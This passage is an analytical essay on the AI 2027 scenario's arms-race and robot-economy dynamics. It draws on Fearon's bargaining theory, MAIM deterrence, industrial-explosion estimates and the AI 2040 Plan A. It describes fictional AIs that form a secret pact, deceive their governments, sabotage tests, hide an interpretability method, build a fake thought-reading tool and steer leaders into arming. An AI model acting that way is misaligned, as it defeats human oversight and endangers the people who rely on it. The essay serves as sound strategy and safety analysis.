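Here c is the damage the war would do to the declining state, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much that state values each period compared with the one before. If δ is 0.9, controlling everything in dispute forever is worth ten times as much as controlling it for one period. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 50 to 56%. Attacking is then worthwhile for the declining state only if the damage would be less than 4% of that total. If the chance is about to reach 60%, attacking is worthwhile even if the damage is as high as 40% of the total. A modest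 further shift in power can therefore make a very reluctant state willing to fight.

In early 2028 DeepCent-2 is the declining party. Its developers have fewer chips than OpenBrain and their research is slower, while Agent-5 is on its way to becoming far more capable than any human in every field. By Fearon's logic, DeepCent-2 should act before the gap grows, perhaps by telling Beijing what it has recognised in Agent-5. But it would then have to explain how it recognised this to the General Secretary, whose safety researchers have already frightened him about misalignment, and he might shut down DeepCent-2 as well.

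Agent-5 has a similar reason not to expose or betray DeepCent-2. Humans therefore help to enforce the pact without knowing it exists, because either AI could turn them against the other. This only works while humans can still switch the AIs off. As humans lose that ability, the AIs need some other assurance that the stronger one won't betray its partner.

Fearon argues that a rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive attack by giving away part of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains. China's build-up could work the same way. Agent-5 gives Beijing a reason to arm, which helps put weapons and factories under DeepCent-2's control, so that DeepCent-2 has something to bargain with later.

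Consensus-1 would give more lasting assurance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions that advanced AI might enable countries to make binding commitments, and the AI Futures Project describes one way. Anyone who can make a superintelligence follow a specification can also make it follow a treaty, so the two parties design a successor bound to their agreement and let it replace their existing systems under mutual inspection. If one party defects when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own machines that now obey the treaty, as well as all of the other side's. Hiding a datacentre is also risky, because a country's own machines will eventually be searching for it.

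The gradual replacement addresses a difficulty that Fearon sees in bargaining over sources of power, which is that a state can use what it gains to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them in this way. Fearon adds that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest transfer sharply changes the military odds. States that can trade land in small enough pieces can keep the odds steady throughout the exchange, and the AIs could do the same with chips.

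The method gives less protection to the weaker party. Suppose computing power is a fair measure of strength and both sides replace their chips at the same rate. If America has twice as much computing power as China, as OpenBrain alone had in August 2027, its AI can still defect and be the stronger side until a quarter of its chips have been replaced. If America has seven times as much, as all American companies together had, it can do so until about 43% have been replaced. DeepCent-2 could ask that America replace a large share of its chips first, but then it would have to trust the design of Consensus-1 even more.

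The design of Consensus-1 is the pact's weakest point. The AI Futures Project says that making a superintelligence obey a treaty will be easy once somebody has solved alignment, and in this ending Agent-4 has solved it for its own purposes. DeepCent-2 still has to check that Consensus-1 will respect its interests, while working with a partner that has already built a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The Chinese AI has improved enough to be described as a superintelligence by 2029, but AI 2027 doesn't say whether it has caught up with the American one. If it hasn't, Agent-5 could perhaps cheat DeepCent-2 as it cheats OpenBrain.

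Agent-5 may decide that cheating isn't worth the risk. Powell (2006), who developed Fearon's theory further, argued that disputes over prizes that seem indivisible, as control of the future might, are really commitment problems. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 also have most of the solar system to divide, and an AI that cares more about reliability than speed may readily give up some of it to avoid a war. DeepCent-2 makes a bargain in the slowdown ending too, with an aligned American AI. If the pact broke down, humans might benefit from the quarrel or be caught in a war between the two AIs. If Agent-5 cheated successfully, humans would not benefit, because Consensus-1 would still not care about their interests.

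### Why nobody attacks

A pact between AIs doesn't by itself prevent a war between governments that don't know about it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems. In AI 2027, China faces this problem in November 2027, after America turns down its offer of a treaty, but its leader doesn't attack.

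He might have held back because he was unsure how America would use its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its rivals, finds that such promises work best while rivals are still unsure of American power and intentions. If they are very confident that America will gain a decisive advantage and will want to exploit it, reassuring them becomes much harder and may need technical breakthroughs. In AI 2027, OpenBrain and the President do little to reassure anyone.

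Fear of retaliation might also have restrained him, as it restrained both sides in the Cold War. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) illustrates this with a simple model. A nuclear first strike succeeds with probability π, and if it fails, retaliation does damage D. Ignoring the fixed cost of attacking, a strike makes sense only if the prize is worth at least (1 − π)D/π. The prize must therefore be worth at least as much as the damage if the chance of success is 50%, and at least nine times as much if it is 10%.

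In that model, nothing similar restrains the race to human-level AI, because the winner dominates so completely that the loser cannot retaliate, and a country that waits doesn't make a global catastrophe any less likely. This result depends on the assumption of complete dominance, which Fearon himself has since questioned. According to Rendall and colleagues, he now argues that submarines and mobile missiles could be protected by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, China could still retaliate in 2028, and neither side would have much to gain from a nuclear first strike. Rendall and colleagues warn, however, that even unfounded fears of such a strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

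Some strategists would rather stop a rival's superintelligence before it exists. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let another turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Rivals would threaten to sabotage the leader's project, first with covert interference and cyberattacks and, if necessary, with physical attacks on datacentres. If every power expects this, none should dare to seek such dominance. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

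In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal by pointing out that AI projects are exposed, because large datacentres are hard to put underground, security at most companies is lax, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states treat fully autonomous AI research as the activity most worth deterring. They also recommend agreed escalation steps and datacentre inspections, which they hope could grow into enforceable treaties.

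Critics doubt that states would know when to act. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that deterrence needs some stage of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks the final stage might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts it lasts months or years.

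Other critics doubt that the threat would change a rival's mind. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that a country which stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because the rival would have to spend resources on protection, which would reveal its intentions. But *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if protection makes projects very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only missile strikes can threaten them, and the standoff becomes dangerously unstable. Peter Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and he and Oscar Delaney have questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart.

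AI 2027 supports several of these doubts. China loses its last spy inside OpenBrain around August 2027, just before Agent-4 appears, and superintelligence arrives about four months later. Both countries have protected their datacentres against hackers, and an earlier American cyberattack on DeepCent did little damage. The Pentagon has a plan for striking Chinese datacentres, but in October those who want to keep using Agent-4 call such strikes extreme and unlikely. China has the stronger motive for sabotage, but the scenario never quite explains why it doesn't try. It may fear retaliation, because more than half of its computing power is at a single site.

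From 2028, the pact better explains why Beijing does not sabotage OpenBrain. Deterrence by sabotage depends on each government's tools still serving that government. Beijing would probably need DeepCent-2 to find the weak points, write the code and judge whether the attack had worked. But DeepCent-2 has agreed to support Agent-5, so it could report that the American defences were too strong.

The AIs also have their own reasons to prevent a large war, which could destroy their datacentres and the industry they still depend on. They need their governments to be frightened enough to arm but not enough to attack. Their control over much of what each government knows would make this easier, but a nervous commander or a faulty sensor could still start a war that neither AI wanted. The race ending doesn't include such an accident.

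### New zones after the arms race

The treaty ends the build-up that was the original reason for the special economic zones. The governments could have closed the zones or restored ordinary regulation, but when the zones become overcrowded with robots and factories in late 2029, more open around the world. Support is easy to find because the early investors have become trillionaires. Large numbers of drones work on the manufacturing needed for space exploration, and the expansion no longer has to be justified by competition with China.

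The treaty stops the arsenals from growing, though AI 2027 doesn't mention anyone dismantling them. But the factories keep multiplying for commercial reasons, and the exemptions spread to countries that were never in the arms race. An emergency exemption generally ends only if it has an expiry date or a government is willing to end it, and AI 2027 mentions neither.

This could mean that the rivalry was needed only at the beginning, to overcome objections to the zones until enough people had a stake in them. Or money might have been enough from the start, and the rivalry only made the zones happen sooner. The second explanation seems to fit the new host countries better, since they accept robot factories without an arms race of their own. But AIs have thoroughly captured political institutions by then, so a government's consent in 2029 is poor evidence of what it would have chosen freely.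 In early 2030 Consensus-1 gets permission just as easily to build on land where people live, a few months before it kills almost all of them.

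## The same robot build-up under an aligned AI

In AI 2027's race ending, Agent-5 wants weapons and factories for itself, so it is hard to tell how far the two governments would have gone without its encouragement. The closest comparison is the slowdown ending, where the American AI is aligned and tells its government the truth. The United States and China still open special economic zones in that ending, some months earlier than in the race ending.

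### A lost lead and a failed negotiation

In October 2027 the committee overseeing OpenBrain votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 used to coordinate, and researchers put the same questions to several isolated copies, whose answers contradict one another. The researchers learn that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read an AI's thoughts and had hidden the method so that it could align its successor to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds Safer-1, which is still misaligned but reasons in English that people can read, so it can't plot without somebody noticing. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

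By December DeepCent has caught up. But the President has used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close down five rival American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain now has half the world's computing power, five times as much as DeepCent. AIs do all the AI research in both countries, so brilliant human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. China fears falling permanently behind. It wants both countries to slow down, and it is considering war if America won't.

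Diplomats discuss war, a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. Both countries have already worked on ways to verify an agreement, such as tamper-resistant devices that report what each chip is doing. The talks lead to no action, which the AI Futures Project blames on politics. Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is convinced that the devices would catch cheating. In the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders rejected a pause because they were winning. Here the two countries' AIs are about equally capable and the talks still fail, so the forecasters apparently expect the rivalry to block an early deal whether or not America is ahead.

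### Safer-3's three options

OpenBrain's researchers use Safer-1 to develop Safer-2, which is aligned, and Safer-2 helps them build Safer-3. By February 2028, Safer-3 is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. It speeds up AI research by a factor of 200, compared with 150 for its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-1. OpenBrain's chief executive consults Safer-3 on most of his decisions, and the President consults it on geopolitics. When they ask it for a way forward, it gives them three options.

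They could do nothing, but if America keeps its AIs restricted while China deploys its own throughout its army and economy, China will gain an overwhelming advantage. They could race hard until America can crush China militarily or bring down its government from within. China might see this coming and start a war, possibly a nuclear one, and it is already making vague threats. Or they could make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants, avoids the risk of war and leaves more time to manage the change.

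A note by the AI Futures Project explains that the third option, a deal, could slow the spread of AI through society and direct it towards peaceful uses rather than weapons. Safer-3 is also not certain that people will keep control of its successors, and thinks it could reduce that danger if it had more room to be cautious.

After consulting his advisers and the committee, the President chooses to race under the slogan "We win, they lose", which AI 2027 takes from the investor Marc Andreessen. The hope is that China won't fight, or that the two sides can settle before a war turns nuclear.

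An honest adviser had told the President about the risk of nuclear war and described a way to avoid it, so ignorance doesn't explain his choice well. He may have thought a deal was out of reach after the failure in December. Safer-3's list also leaves out options in between, such as starting to build while negotiations continued. Its only option besides racing and a deal was "do nothing", so a President who had given up on a deal would almost have to race.

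DeepCent-1 makes similar arguments in Beijing, and both countries announce zones for a rapid robot build-up without the usual red tape. But in the slowdown ending, only the American adviser is known to be honest. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned, as Agent-4 was, and in January the Chinese leadership settled for a quick fix because a slower one would have meant losing ground. AI 2027 doesn't say whether DeepCent-1 slanted its advice.

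### From cars to robots

The United States builds about a million cars a month. The AI Futures Project estimates that if OpenBrain bought 10% of the car factories and converted them, it might make 100,000 robots a month. In the story, OpenBrain begins doing this in February and is forecast to make a million robots a month by mid-year.

The first estimate assumes that a factory can make one robot for every car it used to make. At that rate, making a million robots a month would require every car factory in the country, so the larger figure depends on new factories, much better methods or smaller machines. That figure also covers every new kind of robot, including driverless vehicles and assembly-line equipment. According to AI Futures Project notes, many of the robots can't move around and are closer to machine tools.

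OpenBrain easily acquires the factories. It is worth $10 trillion, so it can pay for them with a fraction of a percent of its shares, and the owners are eager to join because they expect huge profits. Government backing also helps. In the race ending, investors had much the same commercial motives.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| American superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
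| Special economic zones | Around mid-2028 | February 2028 |
| A million robots a month | End of 2028 | Forecast for mid-2028 |
| US–China treaty | 2029 | July 2028 |

Superintelligence comes four months later in the slowdown ending than in the race ending, but the robots come about six months sooner. The gap may be wider, because the slowdown figure seems to cover only OpenBrain's production, while the race figure may combine both countries. But the slowdown figure is only a forecast within the story, and the AI Futures Project never confirms that OpenBrain met it.

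One possible reason for the earlier start is that the contest is closer. In the race ending America's lead is growing, but in the slowdown ending it has used up its lead on safety work and has only begun to recover it. A government that is barely ahead has more reason to hurry. If this is the reason, AI 2027 implies that a closer race brings the handover forward even when the AI is loyal. But AI 2027 doesn't give this explanation, and its dates for the race ending are loose enough that the difference could be unintentional.

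### Weapons and public opposition

In March most voters want AI development to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval is around −20%. Every presidential candidate promises some mixture of winning the race and staying safe. The build-up goes ahead while the public is still hostile, whereas in the race ending most people are content by mid-2028.

Safer-4, the first superintelligence in this ending, arrives in April. Its tests and safety case look sound, but AIs wrote most of them. Some of the human researchers beg for more time and are refused because DeepCent is close behind. Readers know that Safer-4 is aligned, but the officials who are about to give it weapons can't be sure. They are in much the same position as the generals who trusted Agent-5. They have more reason for confidence, since people could read the thoughts of Safer-1 and Safer-2, but the checks on each later model depend on the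 model before it.

In May the zones are running, and AIs direct the factory workers much as they do in the race ending. Most of the new robots go to factories and construction sites, but the Pentagon has first priority, and many of the machines are drones and missiles. The robot army is much smaller than human armies but far more advanced. People grow more afraid of a robot uprising. Still, the AI Futures Project writes that the arms race compels both sides to keep going and to trust their AIs with more.

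The same month, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 to the public, with instructions to improve people's feelings about AI. According to an AI Futures Project note, nobody tells the public about these instructions. Safer-4 is honest with the people who command it, but they use it to influence public opinion.

### The bargain with DeepCent-2

At a summit in June, American diplomats warn the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model's weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to use their own machines to run a set of tests that Safer-4 has designed. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans point out that it could have sabotaged the tests, since it more or less runs security at the Chinese datacentres. The talks make no further progress. Lie detectors wouldn't have settled the dispute either, because China would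 distrust an American one and DeepCent-2 could tamper with a Chinese one.

In this case, the rivalry gives Chinese leaders a reason to doubt a true accusation against their misaligned AI. America has the best evidence against DeepCent-2, but it also gains the most if China switches the AI off. Chinese leaders would have had to believe their enemy over an adviser that had already proved useful to them.

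In July DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4 in a way it could deny if the message leaked, perhaps through hints planted in its public writing. It admits that it cares nothing for China and regards the Chinese population as an annoyance. It wants to accumulate computing power and pursue research forever. Because Safer-4 and America are stronger, it offers Safer-4 property rights to most of the resources in space and would take the rest itself. It doesn't much mind what happens on Earth, and in exchange for a few percent more of space it would let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government and install an American puppet.

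Neither AI trusts the other, so they rely on a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1, as in the race ending's treaty. They also write a decoy treaty for the public that seems to give both countries nearly everything they want. The machinery that enforces the decoy also enforces the secret bargain. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation accurately to the White House, so the American government knows what it is accepting.

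This is the alliance between a rogue AI and a foreign enemy that American officials had feared in 2027, but the victim is China. DeepCent-2 exploits the rivalry by betraying China to the United States. It needs enough control over China's defences to make its cooperation valuable, but it doesn't need a larger arsenal than the United States has.

By September the arms build-up has slowed. In October the number of robots and factories is still growing exponentially.

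### Who commands the robots

A large AI in a datacentre can steer the new robots over the internet. Robots that lose the connection fall back on small onboard AIs, which can handle most simple jobs. Anyone who commands the datacentre AIs therefore commands most of what the robot army can do.

In 2028 the AI is controlled by the Oversight Committee, a group of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Each member can read the logs of the others' conversations with the AI, so none of them can easily use it to plot in secret. All members must approve any change to the document that sets the AI's goals and rules. During the 2028 election, the Vice President's opponent argues that Congress should control the AI instead. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and he wins easily.

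Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread through China, and the government's own AIs sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows, and then elections. The American and Chinese AIs had been planning this for years. Similar events happen elsewhere, and countries join a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control.

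For Beijing, the handover ends in the loss of the state, although the Chinese people survive and get to vote. The AI Futures Project leaves open whether Americans keep their democracy. The committee might split and give up its power to Congress, and eventually to the public, or it might use the AIs to keep power indefinitely. Congress could do little to stop it if all the AIs in the government, the economy and the armed forces took the committee's side. In a note, the AI Futures Project gives the committee the same role as the misaligned AIs in the race ending, and calls both "Conditioners", C. S. Lewis's word for people who can shape all later generations as they please.

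### Rivalry in both endings

In the slowdown ending, the US government waives regulations, backs the robot factories and arms the robots after hearing honest advice that included a safer course. This shows fairly clearly that, within the story, the government doesn't need a lying AI to persuade it to do these things. Agent-5's deceit in the race ending may have sped up the handover or made it more complete, but it mainly affects whom the robots serve afterwards.

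The AI Futures Project's two endings are weaker evidence than two separate forecasts would be, because some of their economic passages are nearly identical. These include the explanation of how fast a robot economy could grow and the account of displaced workers who are happy to lose their jobs. The forecasters may not have considered separately whether an aligned AI would lead to the same build-up. They also say that the aligned-AI ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and depends partly on luck.

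The larger difficulty is that both endings take place during an arms race, so they compare an honest AI with a dishonest one only under rivalry. Neither describes what a government would do with an honest AI and no serious competitor. The slowdown ending contains only two hints about this. Safer-3 believes a deal with China could have brought slower deployment and fewer weapons, which implies that rivalry affects the pace of the handover and how much of it goes to the military. After the treaty of July 2028, weapons production slows while the factories keep multiplying. This suggests that factories, once built, can keep multiplying without an arms race, but by then the government had already granted the exemptions and OpenBrain had bought the plants.

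The forecasters' estimates of speed don't isolate the effect of rivalry either. Alexander told Patel that reaching a million robots a month would take about a year, assuming that a government in an arms race would clear obstacles. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that the team started from how fast economies had changed when political will was strong, as in the Second World War, and then guessed how much superintelligence would speed this up. Without a rival, that political will would have to come from somewhere else.

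Kokotajlo thinks economic incentives would drive much of the robot build-up. He said investors who had already made a fortune from superintelligence would be eager to pay for robots, and that even without China "there's still just ordinary economic competition". He said international regulation could slow the build-up, though he doesn't expect any.

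## Robot economies that need no arms race

Some writers on AI describe economies in which AI comes to run the factories without an arms race, because owners make money from it or because most people live better. If they are right, the robot factories in AI 2027 could have appeared without any fear of China, although the weapons might not have.

### Factories for profit

Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, makes the most detailed argument of this kind in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes an AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, but no superintelligence or new inventions. He argues that such an AI could also run machines, because industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century and have lacked only a controller that could see and think.

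The machines would also be cheap. Binder supposes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. It would then pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working around the clock. The six-week estimate is a little generous, since many jobs don't run day and night, and a robot also needs electricity, repairs and computing power. In a job with a 40-hour week, the robot would pay for itself in about six months, which few investments match.

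To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. The latest detailed set covers 402 industries in 2017. He combines it with the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it makes all its own inputs. Today Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment, because extra factories would have nobody to work in them. Once factories can also make robot workers, the supply of labor no longer limits growth, and most of the output can go into expansion.

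On these figures, physical output doubles about once a year. Allowing for the time it takes to build things lengthens the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If people kept half the output for themselves, the economy would double every 20 months. The economists Trammell and Korinek, taking a more theoretical approach, similarly find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. That fits AI 2027, where Agent-5 is already a superb researcher but still needs factories.

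Binder doesn't think regulation could prevent this for long. In *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he argues that competition makes restraint unstable. If one American state banned the robots, factories would open in the next state, which would collect the profits. The same would happen between countries, where he expects that "someone would say yes".

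His argument therefore depends on competition, but not on an arms race. A government that fears losing investment to a neighbour, even an allied one, has a reason to waive building permits. Competition for investment explains the factories well and the exempted zones fairly well. It explains much less well why an army would let machines fire without a person's approval, since a factory owner gains nothing from that.

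In Binder's account, growth comes first and leads to military competition. If economies double every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times its rival's output, which it could turn into shells and drones. The same worry appears in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill. They divide the industrial explosion into three phases. First, AI directs human workers, as Agent-5 does through smartphones and glasses. Then autonomous machines build copies of themselves. Finally, factories assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill also consider the case for doubling times as short as a week, and the limits natural resources would set.

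They discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build human-level AI and still win the race to industrial dominance, and whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. A country that began with a quarter of world output and doubled its output every year would overtake all the others combined in about 19 months if their output stayed constant. But the others would respond, so a purely commercial boom could start an arms race.

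### What the picture of 2030 assumes

In the race ending, the zones are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. By early 2030, the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 then spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it kills nearly everyone in mid-2030.

The AI Futures Project doesn't say how many robots exist by then. The following calculation is not theirs, but it gives a rough idea. If monthly output starts at r and doubles every T months, the number of robots built in t months is

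r × (T / ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. Here r is one million and t is 18 months, from the end of 2028 to the middle of 2030. For T, the AI Futures Project estimates that a fully independent zone economy would double in about a year, and that trade with the human economy makes the time shorter. It also writes that growth in its story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 31.6. Dividing today's doubling time of about 20 years by that factor gives 7.6 months. A three-month doubling time is included in the table to show what much better technology might do.

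| Doubling time | Monthly output in mid-2030 | Robots built in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.8 million | 32 million |
| 7.6 months | 5.2 million | 46 million |
| 3 months | 64 million | 273 million |

The first two results are close because neither economy has time for many doublings in 18 months. A moderate error in the doubling time therefore makes little difference to the robot population. With a three-month doubling time, the economy doubles six times, and the total is more than eight times as large as with a twelve-month doubling time.

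None of these totals comes close to filling an ocean. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that a factory can make about 0.09 humanoid robots a year per square foot of floor, similar to the figure for car factories. At that rate, assembly plants making 64 million robots a month would need about 800 square kilometres, roughly the area of New York City. Mines, power stations and suppliers would need far more, but even a hundred times that area is about 0.02% of the ocean.

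The robot economy would have to double almost nine more times to spread from there over a tenth of the ocean. At three months per doubling, that takes more than two years, and the story includes no extra time for this. The AI Futures Project also mentions faster possibilities. Some plants and insects double in weeks, and it imagines an engineered alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. At that speed, nine doublings take less than five days.

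The scenario's picture of 2030 depends on technology changing before that year begins, from factories that copy themselves in months to something that copies itself in days or weeks. Kokotajlo claims that the story doesn't need its more exotic technologies. That may be true of the killing, which takes only biological weapons and drones, but the crowded ocean is hard to explain without the exotic technologies.

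Whether the AI can do without people matters more to the plot. Thirty-two million robots is about a fifth of the number of workers in the United States, though a robot can work four times as many hours in a week. If the robots were as versatile as people, they might be able to run a fair-sized industrial country. But many of the robots in AI 2027 are closer to machine tools, so people or other machines would still have to do jobs such as climbing electricity pylons.

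### The case for slow deployment

The calculation assumes production of a million robots a month at the end of 2028, which is itself a bold forecast. Denain and Rivière put the world's output of humanoids in 2025 at about 16,000. They estimate how many the world could be making at the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, so that money was no obstacle. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The zones in AI 2027 reach 12 million a year two years earlier.

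The comparison isn't quite fair, because the scenario's figure includes robots of every kind. In 2025 the world already made about 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, though most of the wheeled robots were vacuum cleaners, which are of little use for building factories.

Construction is the first delay. According to Denain and Rivière, a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West, while converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. The zones in the race ending open around the middle of 2028, so even conversions would barely be finished by December. Robots also need precision gears called reducers, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Today's entire output of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Makers could expand output 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand soared,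 since the gears don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip-making. But they would have to build their own factories first.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. A superintelligence could design robots with fewer scarce parts, find idle machinery and avoid many mistakes, though it would still have to wait for concrete to harden. Denain and Rivière disagree with the AI Futures Project mainly about how much time a superintelligence would save, and evidence from existing factories can't settle the question.

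Even Binder expects a slow start, because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few of the machine tools that a robot boom would need. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot output would climb from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. His annual doubling applies to an economy already rebuilt around machines, whereas AI 2027 has similar growth within months of the zones opening.

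He is less worried about raw materials. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would have little effect on growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

Jobs that robots can't do could also slow growth. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone who had lost a job could move to the remaining tasks. This assumes that they could learn those tasks, which is doubtful if the last one is repairing chip-making equipment. But 20-fold growth takes more than four doublings. At 7.6 months per doubling, the robot economy would complete only two or three before mid-2030, so the shortage would probably come too late to matter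 in AI 2027.

Slow adoption is a better objection to the scenario than to Binder's argument. He points out that nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years' delay in using it matters little by comparison. That seems fair for an economist interested in the whole century. But people could discover Agent-5's deception in those few years, so an arms race would help Agent-5 most by shortening the delay. Profit may be enough to get the factories built eventually, but a frightened government can get them built before anyone has properly checked who is running them.

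### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) describes a robot economy without an arms race. It is a recommendation that its writers don't expect governments to follow. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains the bargain in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The US and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips, trace about 98.5% of existing chips and move them into datacentres that each side can inspect. They raise the permitted level of AI together and stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Billions of copies of these AIs then spend years working out how to make a superintelligence safe.

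The slowdown affects only AI's abilities. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo describes an economy growing by about 85% a year in 2032–33, enough to double in less than 14 months. Countries cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a citizens' dividend gives everyone else an income.

According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review on LessWrong, the plan also limits growth in the total production of robots and computing power to fourfold a year. The American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots, and companies pay around $200,000 for permission to build each one.

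A fourfold increase each year is a doubling every six months, so the robot cap in a plan for slowing down still allows faster growth than the 7.6-month doubling time implied for the economy in AI 2027. If a robot costs $30,000, as Binder supposes, companies are paying more than six times as much for the permit as for the robot. Companies would evidently build many more robots if governments let them, even without military pressure. The reviewer expects the permits would cost even more, but predicts overall growth of only 30 to 60% a year, even under restrictions weaker than the planners want. Even at 30%, the economy would double in under three years.

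Plan A has special economic zones too, but governments use them to add rules instead of waiving them. AI-run industry may operate only inside the zones, and inspectors from rival countries watch what it makes. Growth has to be monitored even when it is meant to benefit everyone, because it also produces the means of war. Alexander gives the example of America growing by 150% a year and China by 100%. After ten years, America's economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than at the start, and America could easily crush China. Someone might also use the new industry to make biological weapons.

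People also watch the AIs closely. As Alexander describes it, guards search everyone who enters or leaves the datacentres, and outside connections are so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out. AIs from other companies and countries check each AI's actions and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Developers keep the AIs' reasoning in a form people can read, which they can do because they are no longer racing.

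Plan A still ends with AI in charge of the most dangerous weapons. Around 2040, once researchers are very sure that their AIs are aligned, governments give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Presidents and party leaders still make everyday policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for no reason or as part of a coup. The planners choose this mainly because they distrust human leaders, including their own, and think a proven AI would be safer, rather than because they fear a foreign enemy. Plan A allows about a decade of checking first, whereas in AI 2027 the generals take humans out of the loop within months, relying on assurances from the AI that benefits. Kokotajlo still sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under the plan.

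Many readers have doubted that the two countries would ever agree. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared danger doesn't produce a deal that both sides prefer to no deal. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspectors can tell each side whether the other is complying, but they can't give either side a reason to keep complying as the balance of power shifts.

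This is close to Fearon's commitment problem, and the planners don't really dispute the danger. Rodriguez and Cox report that the planners give something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Friedman cites the planners' estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly damaged within ten years. By then both countries would have far more robots and chips to race with. The plan tries to address this by making sure each side can destroy the other's new datacentres if the deal fails, with similar provisions for the robots. Friedman points out that valuable, deliberately vulnerable targets may tempt a nervous government to strike first.

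The reviewer on LessWrong expects the cap on robots to be the hardest part of the negotiations to settle. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on the number each country already has. The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

But these objections to the treaty are no reason to think companies would stop wanting robots if the talks failed. The factories would probably be much the same but have fewer inspectors, and each government would have a new reason to worry about what the other's were making.

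### Losing control without a plot

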